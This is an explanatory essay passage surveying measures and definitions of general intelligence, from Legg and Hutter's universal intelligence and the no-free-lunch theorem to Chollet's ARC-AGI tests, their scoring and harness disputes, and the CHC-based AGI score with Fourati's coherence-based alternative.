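Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider the simpler guess the intelligent one and want agents that make such guesses to score well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on making decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

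Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out every shorter one. Some programs run forever, and no procedure can always tell which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so a computer can approach the true value but never finish the calculation. A practical test has to use a sample of environments and a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter suggested a substitute that also accounts for a program's running time.

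### A case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Reward in the 3-bit environment | Reward in the 5-bit environment | Reward in the 10-bit environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Broad agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.079 |
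| Complex specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

The broad agent gets half of 0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.00098, which is about 0.079. It is the only agent that scores above zero in all three environments, yet it loses to one that scores zero in two of them. It would need to score about 0.8 in every environment to win.

The measure therefore combines breadth with performance, which Morris and colleagues kept apart in their grid, rather than counting how many environments an agent can handle. It gives most of the credit for success in simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same criticism of the full sum. Performance in environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits almost completely determines the score, although almost all environments are more complex. A computer normally uses about 100 bits to store a twelve-letter word.

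The toy case exaggerates the problem because a single environment accounts for most of the total weight. If we add three more 5-bit environments and the broad agent scores 0.5 in each, its total rises to 0.1255, narrowly beating the simple specialist. The full sum includes infinitely many environments, so an agent that masters only one will usually miss most of the available reward.

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of a specialist. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in their measure, and Deep Blue does badly at everything else. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. This ranking fits the intuition that Deep Blue is narrow, but it also shows that the score is a poor measure of usefulness, since the basic learner has little practical use.

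Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well a person would score on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than people.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter had to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice matters little for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because a program for one machine can run on another through a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. But an environment's weight falls exponentially as its shortest program gets longer, so a 20-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

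In the toy case, a different machine might need 10 bits for the first environment and only 3 for the third. The simple specialist's score would then fall from 0.125 to 0.001, the complex specialist's would rise from 0.001 to 0.125, and the broad agent's would stay at 0.079. The ranking would reverse even though the agents' abilities had not changed.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that rankings could change in this way. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how severe the change can be. It starts with AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, and constructs an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward. On a suitable machine, this environment can have 99% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that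 starts differently scores at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter also prove that any strategy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, scores as close as we like to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

One objection to these proofs is that they use contrived reference machines. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between them would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a machine to have a short translator to and from a standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines mathematically, but also failed.

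These proofs refute the idea that mathematics alone can supply a neutral standard, though they don't show that measures based on two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems very differently. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid the cultural biases of human intelligence tests, but somebody still has to decide which environments count most.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A different mathematical result seems to count against the idea of general intelligence. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* for search methods. In the theorem, a problem is any way of giving each of a finite set of candidates a score from a finite set, and a method tests candidates one at a time without repeating any. If all possible problems count equally, every method, including choosing at random, gets the same average results after the same number of tests.

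Similar theorems apply to learning. Suppose a program is given two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and one that always predicts the opposite is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, both programs are right half the time, and so is any other program.

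Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each turn up 45% of the time, and the other six sequences share the remaining 10% equally. The program that repeats the last digit is now right about 93% of the time, and its opposite about 7%. The theorem still holds, but its average weights all eight sequences equally, so it no longer matches how often these programs are right.

The real world is much more like this second case. Tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's, and objects usually stay where people leave them. A learner that expects such regularities can do better than chance across a huge range of real problems, though it does worse in imaginary worlds where the regularities fail. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is better than others without making any assumptions, but not one that is good at nearly everything people or machines are likely to meet.

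Legg and Hutter similarly answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. This is correct, but it means that their "universal" agent also relies on an assumption, namely that simple environments matter more. They accept that another theorem might limit how well any computable agent can score, though they knew of none.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

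This technical question became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember and search enough positions. LeCun had made the point more politely in an earlier talk in Paris, where Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as calling AGI "kind of a misnomer" and preferring "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

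Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought the same was true of the large models AI companies train. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right", according to Webull.

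LeCun's chess example is weaker than it looks because it shows that people perform poorly compared with machines, while generality concerns the range of things a person can learn. The same person can learn chess, plumbing and Portuguese, and would not be narrow for being mediocre at all three.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite weakness of making generality too easy to achieve. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop can also carry out any computation, and with a suitable program it can learn by trying one hypothesis after another. But a laptop that needed longer than the age of the universe to learn a simple task, such as tying a shoelace, would not count as generally intelligent. Generality depends on how much a system can learn with the resources it has.

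LeCun and his co-authors made this reply in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

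The fraction is certainly tiny. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 combinations and about 10³⁰⁸ different rules for answering yes or no to each. Most have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise all 1,024 answers. But it is hard to see why failing to learn patternless rules should count against someone's general intelligence, since no other learner could do much better. Echolocation is a stronger example from Goldfeder and colleagues, because it is a useful skill with plenty of structure and some animals are far better at it than people.

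### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), and to measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and also learn important skills that humans lack.

They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent because human abilities aren't general. They reject François Chollet's human-centred measure of learning efficiency for this reason, although Chollet also says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition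 as infeasible because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments.

This last criticism doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives any agent a score and doesn't require it to meet a standard in every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues support the criticism with the no-free-lunch theorem and add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But the theorem gives all environments equal weight, which Legg and Hutter don't, and the energy argument assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next.

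SAI has some of the problems that its proponents find in AGI. They criticise definitions based on performance because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks, but measuring the speed of learning also requires choosing which tasks to teach. Someone has to decide which tasks are "important", and a hospital, an army and a toy company would draw up very different lists. SAI would also be harder to achieve than many versions of AGI, since Morris and colleagues require only the level of a typical skilled adult for "Competent AGI".

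The proposal is more useful for shifting attention from what a system can do to what it can learn. In the terms used earlier, SAI is a general learner held to a superhuman standard of performance. The definition doesn't specify whether one system must keep all the skills it acquires, so a method like AlphaZero's, which produces a separate specialist for each task, might qualify if it worked on every important task.

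### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes the argument about choosing tasks to its conclusion. For Majumdar, a claim that a system is AGI is incomplete unless it specifies four things:

- a family of tasks;
- a probability distribution over them, which determines how often each task comes up;
- a measure of performance;
- a budget for resources such as compute, memory, time and training examples.

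Majumdar writes that without these, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined". The simplest measure of generality is the system's average performance on tasks drawn from the distribution, within the budget.

Suppose a chatbot scores 0.9 on office tasks and 0.3 on household tasks, while a robot scores 0.5 and 0.8. If 80% of the tasks are office tasks, the chatbot averages 0.78 and the robot 0.56. If 80% are household tasks, the chatbot averages 0.42 and the robot 0.74. Which of them is more general depends on the mix of tasks someone chooses.

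Legg and Hutter's formula fits this scheme closely. Its weights serve as the distribution, and the choice of reference machine determines those weights. This makes Leike and Hutter's result less surprising, because almost any agent can score well under a sufficiently strange distribution.

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI. This matters most when AGI is a yes-or-no label. If AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, a system that only just qualifies will stop qualifying if tasks it can't do become slightly more likely. Its average score is much more stable, since moving 0.1% of the probability from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale. Performance can fall much further if the tasks themselves change slightly, as DeepMind found with highly skilled systems that failed at modified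 versions of familiar tasks.

Majumdar also concludes that no computable procedure, including one that the system runs on itself, can certify AGI both reliably and in every case. Engineers can still test a particular system on a large sample of tasks and estimate how often it will succeed.

Generality is still meaningful even though it is relative. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but drivers rarely have to say that they are measuring it against the road. People can likewise call a system "general" without listing the tasks when they all have the same ones in mind. In debates about AGI, people often have different tasks in mind, and Majumdar's four requirements are a good way to find out where they differ.

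### What is verbal and what is about building machines

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Hassabis accepts that finite systems have to specialise, and LeCun and his co-authors accept that people can learn a remarkable range of skills. LeCun also expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* observed that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI. LeCun and Hassabis could agree on everything a future machine would do and still disagree about whether to call it general.

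Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about current systems than their exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, both said that today's large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune, and Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI. LeCun goes further in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, where he suggests that language models aren't intelligent at all, because the sign of intelligence is solving new problems without prior training.

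This leads to a real disagreement about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues favour *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and world models, which let a system plan by predicting the consequences of its actions. Language models also learn by predicting parts of their data, so the dispute is mainly about what a system should predict. LeCun thinks the real world is too complicated to capture in tokens. Hassabis includes existing large models among the systems that could in theory learn anything computable. Researchers can compare these approaches experimentally without first agreeing on what "general" means.

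Whether to build one broad system or many specialists is also a practical question. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system can usually improve more at a narrow task if it doesn't also have to cover unrelated ones. They draw analogies from biology and economics, where competition often rewards specialists. Gato's Atari results fit their view, but its block-stacking results show that training on other tasks can also help. The better choice will depend on how much the tasks have in common and how often the system will meet new ones.

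## ARC-AGI: generality as efficient learning of new skills

Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had proposed a similar standard several years earlier and built a test for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score on a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce the skill by writing their own knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's builders did, or by giving it almost unlimited practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Either kind of program may fail when the task changes.

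Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. This measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Someone who plays decent chess after a hundred games has learned more efficiently than a program that needed millions, even if the program plays better.

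### The definition in symbols

Leaving out some details, Chollet's formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of w × G / (P + E)

- w is the value placed on reaching a given level of skill at the task.
- G is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that a system can't get from the practice material alone.
- P stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system contained before it started.
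- E is *experience*, the relevant new information it received while practising.

Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task with w = 1 and G = 0.6. The first has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The second has the same priors but needs experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.6. The third has the same experience as the first but priors of 0.7, so it also scores 0.6. The formula lowers the score equally whether developers supply the extra 0.5 as training data or as built-in knowledge.

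Nobody can compute this measure exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's, and somebody has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet openly limits the tasks to ones suited to people. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, a 2020 summary, explains that he wanted tests built on "core knowledge", which includes elementary geometry, arithmetic, physics and the idea of an agent with goals. If people and machines both start with roughly this knowledge and see the same few examples, their scores should mostly reflect how well they learn.

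### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet's first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The second grid is identical except that the space inside each loop is yellow. Most people work out the rule within seconds, although the puzzle is new to them.

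Computers did very poorly at this for years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5% in December 2024 using an enormous amount of computation per puzzle, and by 2026 the leading models were scoring near the maximum. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. A person who understands the loop puzzle could also pick out a wrongly coloured grid or draw a new example.

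ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. Many puzzles combine several rules or have a rule that changes with context, and the designers tried to remove puzzles that a program could solve by testing huge numbers of simple transformations. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and contests, declared that AGI was still unsolved and needed new ideas. Larger commercial models, which the contest's computing limits exclude, did better. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle. Human testers had received $5 a puzzle plus a fee for turning up.

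A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with a score of 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Chen's team says in its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), that the program used open-source AI and had no internet access.

The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Faisal also mentions a network with only 76 million weights that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's standard, that may be more impressive than a higher score from a model trained on much of the internet.

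### Games without instructions

The third test, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, called this the first major change of format since 2019. ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 handmade games, each with several levels played on a 64-by-64 grid. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, and the organisers use 55 for their own tests of AI models and reserve the other 55 for the contest.

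Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. They must then use that knowledge in the next level, which recombines the rules or adds new ones. In one game, one control rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to recreate a pattern shown in the corner. The player must discover that the container's orientation determines which side gets the paint.

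ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models failed at such games in the spring of 2026. In the paint game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had observed what both controls did within six moves but never combined them into a plan. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as teleporting its character. This mistake stopped it on the second level, which required pushing objects. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, some of them correct, but its broad prior knowledge was sometimes a handicap because it kept comparing the games to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

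### How one level is scored

ARC Prize scores an agent by comparing the number of actions it takes with a human baseline. The Decoder reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player on each level, so that a single lucky or brilliant run would matter less. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, so that a very good result on one level can make up for a slightly poor result on another.

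With h for the baseline and a for the agent's actions, the score for a completed level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If four people complete a level in 18, 20, 24 and 40 actions, the baseline is 24, because ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts when the number of players is even.

- An agent that takes 24 actions scores 1.
- An agent that takes 48 scores (24/48)² = 0.25.
- An agent that takes 240 scores 0.01.
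- An agent that takes 20 would score 1.44, but the cap reduces this to 1.15.

Under the launch rules, the baseline would have been 20 and the agent that took 48 actions would have scored 0.17. Later levels count for more in a game's total, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* averages these totals over all the games.

Thinking between moves doesn't count against the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, acknowledges that reducing data, time, compute and risk to a count of actions was an "opinionated" decision. The count makes it easy to compare people and machines, but it covers only part of Chollet's definition. It reflects experience within a game and leaves out everything a model learned in training, including any practice on similar games that its developers arranged. Using new games reduces the benefit of such practice but can't eliminate it.

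### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. These are the results since then with ARC Prize's standard harness and, where reported, a second harness it calls the Provider Adapter.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
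| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures are from Faisal's report. The ARC-AGI-3 contest, which requires programs to run offline, had a lower winning score of 72.56%, and its $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

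The squared penalty exaggerates the speed of this rise, because an agent that finishes every level but takes ten times as many actions as people scores about 1%. The forum writer momom2 called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, meaning that the designers had picked a measure to get a striking result. The criticism is partly fair, because the human figure means that people can solve every game, while the AI figure measures efficiency. But the recorded games show that models in the spring often failed to understand the rules at all, so they would also have scored poorly on a measure based only on completion.

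### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, at a cost of $26,098. Its best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, which it reached at high rather than maximum effort for $18,817.

The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, not selected for experience or ability with puzzles. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

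The median is a demanding standard because it includes only people who completed the level. ARC Prize recorded 342 human attempts on the 25 public games, and 145 of them (about 42%) ended in a solution. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48%. Astra therefore did considerably better at these games than a typical tester.

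Astra also cost far more than people did. If $18,817 paid for one attempt at each of the 55 games, Astra cost about $340 a game. People received roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it. Most of that money pays for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. Astra needed less experience than people but vastly more energy, and Chollet's formula counts only the experience.

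### Which harness is the fair test

OpenAI had started the argument about harnesses in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company's engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of past moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the private reasoning and used *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, Sol raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI said that it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

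ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The harness provides all the information needed to solve a game without specifying what the model should write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize also accepts that people reasonably want to know how a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it, and now publishes both scores.

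The Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people. Human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and it would be strange to test a person's ability to learn by making them forget it after each move and rely on notes. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, although it partly measures how well they take notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which had also appeared in TNW's own coverage. Those scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

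It isn't clear exactly why the adapter helps so much. Astra scored 96.7% with it even when reasoning effort was set to "none", which should leave little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses may therefore explain much of the improvement. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low effort, so that score doesn't always rise with reasoning effort.

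Other harnesses add more than memory. One, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs to plan routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, although the model's standard score was 30.2%.

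Chollet's definition suggests that any knowledge of the games that engineers put into a harness should count among the system's priors and lower its intelligence score. A general method for remembering past work contains no information about any particular game, so there is much less reason to count it as a prior. Tools that the model writes during play are harder to classify, but the model, rather than an engineer, has adapted the system to the game.

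TNW objects that "an assembled system" scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection is slightly overstated, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on. But the scores do show that the same weights can look like a mediocre or an excellent learner depending on the software around them. A general learner in this sense is a model together with its harness, so a claim that a model is general is incomplete unless it specifies the harness. Astra's weights never changed during a game, so Sutton would probably not accept either score as evidence of the kind of learning he wants.

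### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system needn't already have every human skill, but it must be able to learn any of them, and not much more slowly than people do.

By this definition, a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not enough to qualify a system as AGI. The foundation said at launch that solving the whole test would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it repeated this in September, when OpenAI was presenting Astra's score as a sign of AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and the foundation says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

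This reasoning is sound. Someone who quickly learns 55 unfamiliar games has shown that they learn that kind of game well, but not that they could learn nursing or carpentry as quickly. In people, such abilities tend to go together, which is why a short test can give some evidence of a person's wider abilities. Nobody has established that the same correlations hold in AI systems. Astra's result is good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat skills from their training data, but much weaker evidence about its ability to learn the other skills a person can acquire.

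### The charge that the goalposts move

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 after models did too well on ARC-AGI-1 for it to remain a useful test, and launched ARC-AGI-3 before anyone had won the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones. Critics can fairly ask whether any score would count as success.

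ARC Prize's answer is that its goal stays the same when the tests change. It wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so a test has served its purpose once it no longer reveals a gap. The record mostly supports this. Chollet's definition has stayed the same since 2019, and the foundation set the standard for beating ARC-AGI-3 in advance, as human-level action efficiency on unseen games. When Astra reached that standard on the organisers' set of games, the foundation said so. The April change to the scoring rules also made the human baseline easier to match.

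A series of tests designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" still gives a one-sided picture. Its designers look for tasks that AI does badly, so low scores at launch show that some gaps remain but don't measure their size across all human skills. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard. That is a reasonable standard, but designers could also fail to think of such tasks because they lack imagination.

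Testing invention in ARC-AGI-4 could change the standard more than any earlier version did. Most people learn new skills all their lives without producing an idea nobody has had before. A low score on ARC-AGI-4 would not show that a system learns less well than a human unless untrained people can pass the test, as they passed earlier versions.

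## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

The ARC games closely test one ability, how quickly a player learns the rules of an unfamiliar game. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover the whole range of human mental abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems against this definition from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

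### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some tests correlate more strongly. For example, people who remember long strings of digits usually remember long strings of letters too.

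*Factor analysis* is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain a pattern in test scores. In people, the largest is the *general factor*, or g, which accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Two people with the same g can still have quite different strengths, because at least half of the variation comes from other sources.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges human abilities in three levels. At the top is g, followed by broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing, and then more than 80 narrow ones, such as quickly scanning a complicated picture. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an influential version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. *A Definition of AGI*, which McGrew co-wrote, calls CHC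 the best-supported model of human intelligence but also refers readers to published criticism of it.

### Ten areas and two models

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the model into ten areas and weighted them equally, at 10 points each, to reward breadth.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
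| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | name a person met the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
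| Visual processing | find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These tasks are descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system on them using the best materials available and judge the results by hand, so two graders may give the same model different scores.

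The most striking result is in memory storage, where neither model scored any of the 10 points because neither kept what it learned once a conversation ended. Four of the points are for linking pieces of information, such as a user and that user's preferences, three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for exact recall. Retrieval is scored separately and concerns what a model already knows. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas quickly but none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. One question used to test for invented facts asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened.

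Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of hiding such gaps. A developer can make up for missing long-term memory by putting a whole project into the prompt, but they argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also deny that searching a database can substitute for memory. This is debatable, because one of the tasks is to remember a shopping list from last week, and an agent that saves notes could plausibly do that. The zero is best read as a score for a model without such help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that testers choose how to treat memory, what weights to use and how to combine scores, even though the theory of human abilities behind the test is much older than the dispute about AGI.

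Scoring 100% is also harder than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover calculus, the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area, not someone with a college degree. Many graduates would score below 100%, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean it had 57% of a typical graduate's abilities.

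The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used the same figures. The 57% score belongs to GPT-5, which was released in summer 2025, so it does not measure the state of AI in late 2026.

### What an average can hide

A system that scores 60 in all ten areas has the same average as one that scores 100 in six areas and 0 in the other four. The first is mediocre in every area, but the second might be unable to see, hear, solve a new problem or remember the previous day. The average hides this difference because high scores in some areas offset low scores in others.

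A *geometric mean* multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The first system still gets 60, but the second gets 0, because a single zero makes the product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a measure between these two, based on the formula

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the score in each area, and p determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which lowers uneven scores further. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. The first imaginary system still scores 60, and the second scores about 16. On the same measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

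Fourati is right that an ordinary average can make a system look more balanced than it is, but the stricter averages are very sensitive to scores near zero. If a lenient grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage instead of zero, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 58, while its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 49. Fourati avoids zeros by replacing them with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If that number were a hundred times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 10.

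Fourati also applies geometric means within each area. This lowers GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to almost zero, because it failed at rhythm, music and the sounds that make up words, despite full marks for transcribing speech. Under an exact geometric mean, a person who understood every word but couldn't keep a beat would score zero for hearing.

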